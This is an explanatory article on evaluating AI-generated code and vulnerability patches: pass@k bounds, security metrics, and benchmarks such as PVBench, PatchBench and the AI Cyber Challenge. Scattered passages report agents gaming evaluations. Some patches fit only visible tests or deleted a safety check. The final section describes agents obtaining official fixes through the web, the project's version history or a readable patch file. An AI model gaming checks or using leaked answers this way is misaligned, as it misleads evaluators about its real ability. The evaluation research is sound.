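Let a be 1 if patch a is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and define b the same way for patch b. Bug 1 puts A one bug ahead of B. Bug 3 adds another to A's lead if patch a is correct, bug 4 takes one away if patch b is correct, and bug 2 doesn't change the difference. A's success rate minus B's is therefore (1 + a − b)/4, which lies between 0 and 50 percentage points. Nafis calls the comparison open because this range includes zero, so the two methods may be equally good.

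If an extra test shows that patch b is wrong, the difference is (1 + a)/4, which is between 25 and 50 points, so A wins whatever the value of a. If the test shows that patch a is wrong, the range is 0 to 25 points and the comparison is still undecided. If patch b passes the extra test, nothing changes, because a patch that passes its tests can still be wrong on an input they don't cover.

In some comparisons, therefore, no number of tests can show that either method is better. Without bug 1, for example, the difference is (a − b)/3. Refuting b leaves a range from 0 to 33 points, refuting a leaves −33 to 0, and refuting both gives a tie. Showing that one method is better requires a test that refutes one patch and evidence, such as a review, that the other is correct.

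The general rule follows from one number, D, the difference in success rates if every unchecked patch is wrong. Let u_A be the share of bugs for which A proposes an unchecked patch that B doesn't propose, and u_B the reverse. Then:

lowest possible difference = D − u_B

highest possible difference = D + u_A

Each refuted patch reduces u_A or u_B but doesn't change D, so testing can show that A is better only if D is above zero, and that B is better only if D is below zero. In the four-bug example, D, u_A and u_B are all 25 points.

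Nafis applied this to 55,466 patches for 488 Defects4J bugs, of which only 3.9% lacked a verdict. A program that chooses the most promising patch for each bug clearly beat other ways of choosing in 12 of 16 comparisons. The other four comparisons, with its closest rivals, were undecided. Counting every unchecked patch as wrong would have put the program ahead in three of them, by 1.0 to 3.1 points. Later evidence confirmed all three wins, but the archive alone would not have been enough to establish them. In the fourth comparison, D was zero, and 34.7 hours of tests over three rounds did not settle it. Re-running archived failures of patches that were copies of the developer's fix took 0.8 hours and settled it by showing that some patches were correct.

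The same reasoning gives a range for valid@k. Suppose 8 of 20 patches for a bug are plausible, and reviewers have confirmed two, refuted three and not yet judged the other three. The estimated valid@5 is 44.7% if those last three are all wrong and 80.6% if they are all correct. More tests can lower the upper figure, but only a review or a match with the developer's fix can raise the lower one. Ordinary pass@k counts every plausible patch as correct, so it equals the top of the range before reviewers have refuted any.

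### When test scores are good enough

Researchers who rely on tests alone have practical reasons. Campos and colleagues argue that reviewing patches by hand isn't feasible at the scale of their study. They cite a study by Ouyang and colleagues in which passing the tests correlated strongly with manually verified correctness, and a later study that concluded overfitting may be a smaller problem than researchers had assumed. Tests also let different teams compare their results. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) counted 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by September 2025, with a median score of 46.6%. At that rate, checking every plausible patch by hand would have meant reading about 30,000 of them.

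Campos and colleagues' own data offer some support. In one experiment, an automatic tool suggested three functions that might contain each of 100 Java bugs, and all three were wrong for 72 of them. Only one of those 72 bugs received any plausible patches, and the researchers attribute those patches to overfitting. These tests therefore almost never accepted an edit to an unrelated function. The experiment doesn't measure how often the tests accept an edit in the right place that fixes the bug for only some inputs, as several of the wrong patches on SWE-bench did.

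The correlation may also weaken when a model has seen the tests. When Campos and colleagues put the failing tests into the prompt, o3-mini's pass@5 on a sample of JavaScript bugs rose from 13% to 68%. The tests may have helped the model understand the bugs, but they were also part of the scoring, so some of the gain could come from patches that fit only the tests. This happened when models refined their patches against visible tests.

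Weak tests do little harm to a ranking if they inflate every agent's score by a similar amount. The rank correlation between the original and corrected orders of the top 30 agents, where 1 means no change, was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with those of SWE-ABS. The order was broadly stable, but SWE-ABS changed it at the top. The first five agents were originally within 2.4 points of one another, and they lost 12.0 to 16.6 points each under SWE-ABS. The leader fell to fifth place and the runner-up took first. Similarly, one of the three agents that Wang, Pradel and Liu studied led another by 7.2 points, but by only 2.2 after they removed every patch that behaved differently from the developer's.

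Close rankings are unreliable even apart from flaws in the tests. Repeated runs of one agent typically vary by about 1.5 points, and Nafis cites a study that found no statistically significant difference between any neighbouring pair among the top 30 entries. Test scores can separate agents that are 20 points apart, unless the harness treats their patches as differently as it treated GPT-4's and RepairLLaMA's. They don't reliably rank agents that are 2 points apart, and they overstate the share of bugs that an agent actually fixes.

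Reviewers can correct pass@1 for wrong patches that pass the tests by checking a random sample of the passing patches, which takes less work than checking them all. Suppose an agent's pass@1 is 55%, and reviewers find that 85 of 100 randomly chosen passing patches are correct. If the tests don't reject correct patches, the agent correctly fixes about 0.55 × 0.85, or 47%, of bugs in one attempt. The standard error from the review sample is about 2 points.

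The same multiplication doesn't work for larger k, because false passes concentrate on the bugs that the model can't fix. For pass@10, reviewers should choose a random sample of bugs, read every plausible patch for each one, and calculate valid@10 from the counts.

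## Vulnerability fixes

A functional test runs a program on inputs chosen in advance. That is good enough for most bugs, because a fault that appears on one input in a million rarely affects anyone. With a vulnerability, the attacker chooses the input, so if a patch blocks all but one of the inputs that reach the flaw, the attacker can use the remaining one.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a security fix. The program must reject or properly handle every input that triggered the flaw, and it must give the right output for every legitimate input. Without the second condition, an agent could pass by deleting the vulnerable feature. In one task, an agent stopped a memory error in a network-analysis library by removing the block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

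PHP bug GH-13094 is a less obvious case. PHP's `range()` function makes a list of evenly spaced numbers or letters, depending on the types of its two arguments. For some pairs of mixed types, a faulty comparison made the function run the code for letters, which read a number as text and crashed PHP.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two patches for this bug. PHP's developers corrected the comparison so that mixed pairs go to the code for numbers. An automated repair system left the comparison unchanged and, just before the point of the crash, added a check that raises an error unless both arguments are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass all of PHP's existing tests.

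But PHP allows mixed arguments. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 to 0.9 in steps of 1, and the test that the developers added with their fix checks for those ten numbers. According to the test's title, this call used to crash PHP. Under the automated patch, it ends in an error instead of returning the numbers. PHP's older tests had no case like it.

### Security versions of pass@k

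Suppose an evaluator draws n attempts at a problem. Of these, c pass the functional tests, s pass both the functional tests and the security checks, and v contain a detected flaw. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, defined secure-pass@k as the probability that at least one of k attempts both works and is secure. The estimate is the usual counting formula with s in place of c:

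secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

CWEval, a benchmark of security-sensitive programming tasks, uses the name func-sec@k for the same idea and func@k for ordinary pass@k.

Fu and colleagues wanted to replace a security rate that didn't measure whether the code worked. That rate was the share of secure programs among the distinct ones that compiled, so a program consisting only of comments counted as secure. It also counted duplicates only once, so a model that wrote the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once had a rate of 50%, although nine of its ten outputs were vulnerable. Tuning a small model for security raised this rate by 18.3 points, to 71.9%. The tuning raised the model's secure-pass@1 by only 3.1 points, to 29.1%, because it lowered pass@1 by 6.9 points.

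Fu and colleagues also defined a rate conditional on working code, which they write as secure@k_pass:

secure@k_pass = 1 − C(c − s, k) / C(c, k)

With k = 1, this is s/c, the share of working programs that are secure. It suits a developer who has tested a program, found that it works, and wants to know how likely it is to be safe. However, a problem with no working attempts scores 0, which lowers the average even if every working program is secure. For example, if 5% of a model's attempts work and all of those are secure, the model would average only about 40% with ten attempts per problem, because about 60% of the time none of the ten works. For k above 1, the formula is also undefined when fewer than k attempts work, because it divides by C(c, k), which is then zero.

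Siddiq, Devareddy and Santos (2024), in *SALLM*, introduced two measures that concern flaws alone. Vulnerable@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts contains a detected flaw, so a lower score is better:

vulnerable@k = 1 − C(n − v, k) / C(n, k)

Secure@k is the probability that all k attempts are free of detected flaws, or 1 − vulnerable@k. It has the same form as pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Code can score well on secure@k and vulnerable@k without working. Of the five models that Siddiq and colleagues tested, StarCoder had the best vulnerable@k on average but the worst pass@k.

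Secure@k also depends on how reliably the checker detects vulnerabilities. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of GitHub Copilot code in which a static analyser found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples and people found it in 74%. Relying on that analyser would make secure@k far too high.

The table shows how much these measures can differ. It assumes that 40% of a model's attempts at a problem work and are secure, 50% work but are vulnerable, and 10% don't work but aren't vulnerable.

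| Measure | Probability that | k = 1 | k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pass@k, func@k | at least one attempt works | 90% | over 99.9% |
| secure-pass@k, func-sec@k | at least one attempt works and is secure | 40% | 99.4% |
| secure@k_pass | at least one of k working attempts is secure | 44.4% | 99.7% |
| vulnerable@k | at least one attempt has a flaw | 50% | 99.9% |
| secure@k | no attempt has a flaw | 50% | 0.1% |

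Like pass@10, secure-pass@10 suits a supervised search. A maintainer who needs to fix one vulnerability can ask for ten patches, check them all for function and security, merge one that passes both checks and delete the rest. With only functional tests, the maintainer would be choosing at random among the working patches, and the chosen patch would be secure 44% of the time.

Suppose that ten developers each ask the same model for this program and use whatever they get. On average, five of them end up with vulnerable code, and the chance that all ten get safe code is 0.1%. Secure-pass@10 is still 99.4%, because it measures only whether at least one of the ten attempts is good.

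Two models can have the same secure-pass@k at every k and pose very different risks. Suppose both write a secure, working program 40% of the time. The first model's secure@10 is 100% if its other attempts all fail without being vulnerable, while the second's is 0.01% if its other attempts are all vulnerable. An agent that merges its first patch for each of 200 vulnerabilities should be judged by secure-pass@1, which gives the share it fixes properly, and by how much damage its other patches do.

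### The gap between working code and secure code

The functionality-security gap is the difference between func@k and func-sec@k. De Moura and colleagues measured it in 32 models from seven families, two proprietary (Google and OpenAI) and five with open weights. They tested three successive versions of each family, including smaller models as well as flagships where a family had them. They used CWEval, which has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task asks for a function that performs a security-sensitive operation, without mentioning security, and the evaluator runs the function on ordinary inputs and on an attack input. Each model attempted each task 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs.

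In the newer results, the latest version in every family wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first version did. Every family, including all five open ones, also narrowed its gap significantly at k = 1, k = 50 or both, though none closed it. These results are more favourable than those of an earlier study of 12 models, which concluded that models were getting smarter but not safer. In that study, the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude Sonnet but not for the open Llama models.

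The improvement was uneven. Google's newest version did not narrow the gap significantly at k = 1, because it had improved almost as fast at writing working code as at writing secure code. Smaller models were usually less secure than the flagships, though the difference shrank over time. Most models still produced code that did not handle line breaks safely when writing to logs or web headers. Some of the newest proprietary models made memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided.

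The gap at k = 50 comes almost entirely from tasks on which the model very rarely writes secure code, while the gap at k = 1 also includes tasks on which it often does. Suppose 90% of a model's attempts at a task work and half of those are secure. The gap is 45 points at k = 1, 5 points at k = 5 and practically zero at k = 50, because 50 attempts nearly always include a secure one. If the model never writes a secure version, the gap is 90 points at k = 1 and 100 at k = 50. Narrowing the gap at k = 50 therefore helps someone who has a security test and can generate 50 attempts, but the gap at k = 1 is the relevant one for a developer who accepts the first answer.

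The score at k = 50 is also sensitive to luck. With 100 attempts per task, one secure, working program on a task with no others raises the whole benchmark's func-sec@50 by 0.4 points.

### The PoC and the developers' tests

Many evaluations of vulnerability repair accept a patch if the proof of concept (PoC) no longer triggers the flaw, and some also run the project's existing tests.

Yu and colleagues tested how much this misses on PVBench, a set of 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects, including PHP, Python's interpreter and the LLVM compiler. They ran three repair systems, PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent, each with two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the six combinations made five attempts at every vulnerability. If a patch stopped the PoC and passed the project's existing tests, they then ran the tests that the developers had added with the official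 fix.

Of the 2,952 patches that passed the basic checks, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' tests. The share ranged from 32.3% to 49.8% across the six combinations. The researchers judged that 680 of these patches changed the right place but broke documented behaviour, as in the `range()` example. Another 515 changed a different function from the one the developers had fixed, usually one nearer the crash. The other 55 used poor coding practices, such as an overflow check that a compiler may remove.

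Their counts also show what happens with many attempts. Pooling all six combinations gives up to 30 attempts per vulnerability:

| Tests | Average over single attempts | At least one of up to 30 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PoC and existing tests | 47.1% | 93.3% |
| Developers' tests as well | 27.1% | 65.1% |

The gap grows from 20 to 28 points. Among the apparent successes, however, the share that also pass the developers' tests rises from 58% to 70%. False passes accumulate as k grows, but here the extra attempts found many real fixes too. The worst cases are the 28.2% of vulnerabilities for which some patches passed the basic checks and none passed the developers' tests. For these, drawing more attempts from the same systems would probably produce mostly wrong patches. (The pooled figures mix several systems, so they aren't the pass@30 of any one of them.)

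PVBench used models from 2025. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) tested three generations of Claude on 112 bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. Each model produced one patch per bug, using the same agent software. The evaluators replayed each PoC ten times because some flaws, such as those that depend on timing, don't appear on every run.

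| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes existing tests | Passes developers' tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the proof of concept for 101 bugs, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests did little to separate good patches from bad ones.

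In Le and colleagues' figures, the rate on the developers' tests, the harder measure, rose by 16.9 points between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, while the PoC rate rose by 12.5. The gap between the two rates narrowed from 33.9 to 29.5 points, which is still large. These figures don't support the paper's description of the developers'-test rate as improving much more slowly than the PoC rate.

Giving the agent a PoC can also affect the two scores differently. For the 62 Go bugs, Le and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.0 with and without a PoC as readable source code. With the PoC, the number of bugs where the model's patch stopped the exploit rose from 43 to 59, but the number where the patch passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. For the 25 C and C++ bugs, most of the PoCs were files that a person or a model can't easily read, and supplying them changed neither score. If a benchmark gives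 the agent the same PoC it uses for scoring, the agent can use the scoring test to guide its search for a fix.

PVBench and the study by Le and colleagues have some researchers in common and both use the `range()` example, so evidence from other groups is useful, especially where it doesn't rely on the developers' tests.

### Inputs near the PoC

When a program crashes, a crash report lists the functions that were running. An agent can often stop the crash by adding a check to one of them, even if the mistake is elsewhere. In one mruby interpreter bug, the compiler produced inconsistent instructions, and the crash came later, when the interpreter ran them. The developers fixed the compiler, while an agent added a check at the point of the crash, which left the compiler's mistake in place and several similar routines unprotected.

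Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to test for this. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, and in each task the official fix is outside the functions in the crash report. They moved each old vulnerability into a newer version of its project and changed the surrounding code so that the historical patch would no longer apply. They then inspected every official fix by hand, dropped those that missed the cause, and removed unrelated changes from the rest to make reference patches.

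Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, provided extra tests for judging an agent's patch. One fuzzer started from the original proof of concept (PoC) and explored similar paths through the program, and another searched more broadly. Each ran for ten minutes per task. Inputs that crashed the vulnerable program but not the one with the reference patch became attack tests. The first fuzzer produced a median of 33 new tests per vulnerability, and the second produced a median of 4.

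Inputs that crashed neither version became tests of legitimate behaviour. Shen and colleagues ran the program with the reference patch three times on each of these inputs and discarded any whose output varied. The agent's program had to handle the remaining inputs without memory errors and give the same output as the reference version. It also had to pass the project's unit tests.

The 11 agents tested were eight general-purpose agent set-ups and the three leading systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency. On average, they stopped the original PoC on 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%. The table shows six of the agents.

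| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Stops all the crashing inputs | Solves the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (AI Cyber Challenge) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck (AI Cyber Challenge) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

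The agents' ranking depends on which check is used. OpenHands with GPT-5 had the fourth-highest PoC score of the 11 agents but ranked eighth on tasks solved. It stopped the PoC on 39 more tasks than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved 4 fewer. The 4-task difference could be due to chance, but chance does not explain the loss of the 39-task lead.

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased three agents' scores by only 1.4 to 2.3 points, or three to five tasks. At $25, no agent ran out of money on more than 1.4% of the tasks. The extra money paid for longer attempts rather than more independent ones. Taken together, the 11 agents solved 146 of the 213 tasks (68.5%), 9 points more than the best agent alone. To benefit from running several agents, a maintainer would have to know which one's patch was right, but PatchBench checks patches against a reference fix, which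 doesn't yet exist for a new vulnerability.

Without a reference, a maintainer can compare the program's output before and after the patch on harmless inputs. This catches a patch that breaks a working feature, but it can't show whether behaviour that the fix is supposed to change is now correct. In the PHP bug, the old program crashed on `range(9.9, '0')`, so there was no earlier output to compare with the error message.

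Shen and colleagues examined 81 Codex patches that stopped the original PoC but failed the fuller validation. In 41 of them, the added check protected only the place where the crash had occurred. Less often, agents added a check so broad that it rejected legitimate inputs, as in the `range()` case.

### Experts and a second attacker

The AI Cyber Challenge provides evidence based on human judgement. In its August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched C and Java projects for vulnerabilities and patched them without human help. The organisers had written most of the 63 vulnerabilities in the scored tasks by hand for the competition, so a model was unlikely to have memorised the fixes.

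Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later ran two other agents on the same vulnerabilities for *SoK*, a review of the competition. The agents were Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent that searches the code and writes patches. Each had three runs per vulnerability. Automatic checks tested whether the program built, the PoC no longer worked and the functional tests passed. Two experts then checked whether the patches that passed were correct.

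| Agent | Accepted by the automatic checks | Wrong on expert review | Correctly patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 20 (38%) | 33 of 63 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 26 (46%) | 31 of 63 |

These results come from three runs, so they are closer to pass@3 than to pass@1. MultiRetrieval passed the automatic checks on 90% of the vulnerabilities but correctly patched 49%. The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and current models may do better.

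Some of the wrong patches stopped an endless loop by setting an arbitrary limit on repetitions, without fixing the cause. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another removed a line that released memory, causing a leak.

The two highest-scoring competition systems did better, with 16% and 21% of their submitted patches wrong. The competition penalised wrong submissions, and these systems tried several PoCs against each patch or had a model review it. One team, Shellphish, also fuzzed each program for five minutes after patching it, and none of its submitted patches was wrong. Zhang and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect strict filtering and which vulnerabilities Shellphish patched.

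A patch can be tested further by attacking the patched program. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one agent write a patch and another look for a different way to trigger the same flaw. On 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, the second agent succeeded in 41% of runs after the patch had stopped the first proof of concept. Each confirmed case became a test that the patch had to pass from then on.

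They scored the final patches with separate PoCs that neither agent had seen. Their method blocked 84.7% of the attack inputs that the official fixes block, compared with 78.1% for a single repair by Claude Code. The gain is smaller than one might expect from the 41%, partly because the single repair already blocked most of the attacks.

Iranmanesh and colleagues also record three outcomes when they replay a PoC: the flaw appears, the program blocks the input, or the run is inconclusive. Recording inconclusive runs separately prevents a common error. A pass-or-fail check would count a patch as a success if the patched program didn't start or the run timed out, because the flaw wouldn't appear.

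### Are the developers' tests too strict?

A valid patch can fail the developers' tests. One PVBench test for Python's interpreter requires a `TypeError` when a program passes an invalid argument. A patch that raised a different type of error would also prevent the crash, but it would fail the test. Some tests for the XML library libxml2 compare the exact wording of error messages.

The review of the 1,250 rejected PVBench patches doesn't show how often this happened, because Yu and colleagues sorted all of them into three kinds of mistake and had no category for an acceptable alternative. They also labelled a patch as having missed the cause if it changed a different function from the developers' patch, but a valid alternative might do that too.

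The tests can also be too lenient. Yu and colleagues read the 1,702 patches that passed the developers' tests and judged 74% equivalent to the developers' fixes. Another 16% worked but were slower or less clear. The other 10%, or 172 patches, got around a safety check instead of fixing the problem, for example by deleting the check. So the pass rate on the developers' tests isn't a strict lower bound on the quality of the patches, although Le and colleagues suggest it is.

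Based on the labels, roughly 29% to 48% of the 2,952 patches that passed the basic checks were wrong. Both figures include the 172 wrong patches that were not rejected. The lower one adds the 680 rejected patches that broke documented behaviour and assumes the other rejected patches were acceptable, while the higher one adds all 1,250 rejected patches. Even at 29%, a score based on the PoC and existing tests would be much too high.

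The other studies support the same conclusion without relying mainly on developers' tests. The experts in the AI Cyber Challenge review found that 38% and 46% of accepted patches were wrong. In PatchBench, 18 Codex patches failed only the strictest check, the comparison of outputs, and a manual review found that none of them fixed the vulnerability. However, about 7% of the patches that PatchBench accepted from Codex and from Atlantis left part of the cause unfixed.

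Official fixes can also be incomplete. Iranmanesh and colleagues found 14 gaps that developers had left in them and closed later, in one case nine and a half years after the first fix. A test written for an incomplete fix can accept an incomplete patch.

A correct patch can also fail because of how the evaluator applies the tests. For one Go project, the agent fixed the flaw and then updated a test file to cover it. The official fix had changed the same lines of that file, so the evaluator could not add the developers' test and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected about 32% of cases in one full run by Le and colleagues, who now restore the original test files before adding the developers' tests.

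### Remembered and leaked fixes

Most vulnerability benchmarks use old bugs whose fixes are public, so a model may have seen the fixes in training. Shen and colleagues looked for signs of this in SEC-bench, a set of 300 C and C++ vulnerabilities, by comparing agents' patches with the historical fixes. Their similarity score allows for differences in comments, message text and formatting. On average, 25% of the patches from three agents were nearly the same as the historical fix, compared with 11% when the same models received only the vulnerable code and a little context, without tools.

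Similarity to the developers' fix doesn't prove that a model memorized it. Many memory errors have an obvious fix, such as checking an index before using it, so two competent programmers might write the same line. The agents could also explore the whole project and test their patches, so they may have matched the developers more often because they found the right fix more often. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the training data are unknown and present the similarity as a warning.

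Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the PoC on 97.3% of SEC-bench tasks and on 97.2% of PatchBench tasks, where the old patches no longer applied. The two sets contain different bugs, but the similar rates are one reason to doubt that the agent's high PoC scores come from remembering patches.

Memorization is a bigger problem for stricter tests, because a model that reproduces the official fix will normally pass the developers' tests too. The patch is correct, but its success gives little information about how the model would handle a new vulnerability. If a model remembers the fixes for a quarter of a benchmark and can work out half of the others, it scores 62.5%, but it would fix only 50% of similar vulnerabilities it had never seen. However, memorization can't explain why so many patches pass the PoC and fail the developers' tests, since remembered fixes would pass both.

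An agent can also find the fix during the evaluation. Le and colleagues documented three routes:

- An agent with web access searched for a bug in a Go compression library, downloaded the official patch and followed it.
- The project's version history was still available to an agent repairing an HTML sanitiser. The bug report mentioned an earlier bug, so the agent looked up that fix in the history and copied its approach almost line for line.
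- The evaluators had stored the official patch for a PHP bug in a folder that the agent could read. Its changes to the code were identical to that patch.

Programmers sensibly look up how a project fixed similar bugs, so an evaluator can't rely on instructions alone to stop an agent from doing the same. Le and colleagues turn off the agent's web tools, replace the project's history with a single starting version, and keep the official patch and tests where the agent can't reach them. If the agent can still run commands that download files, the network connection needs to be blocked too. Six of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed supply the project's full history, which can include the official fix.
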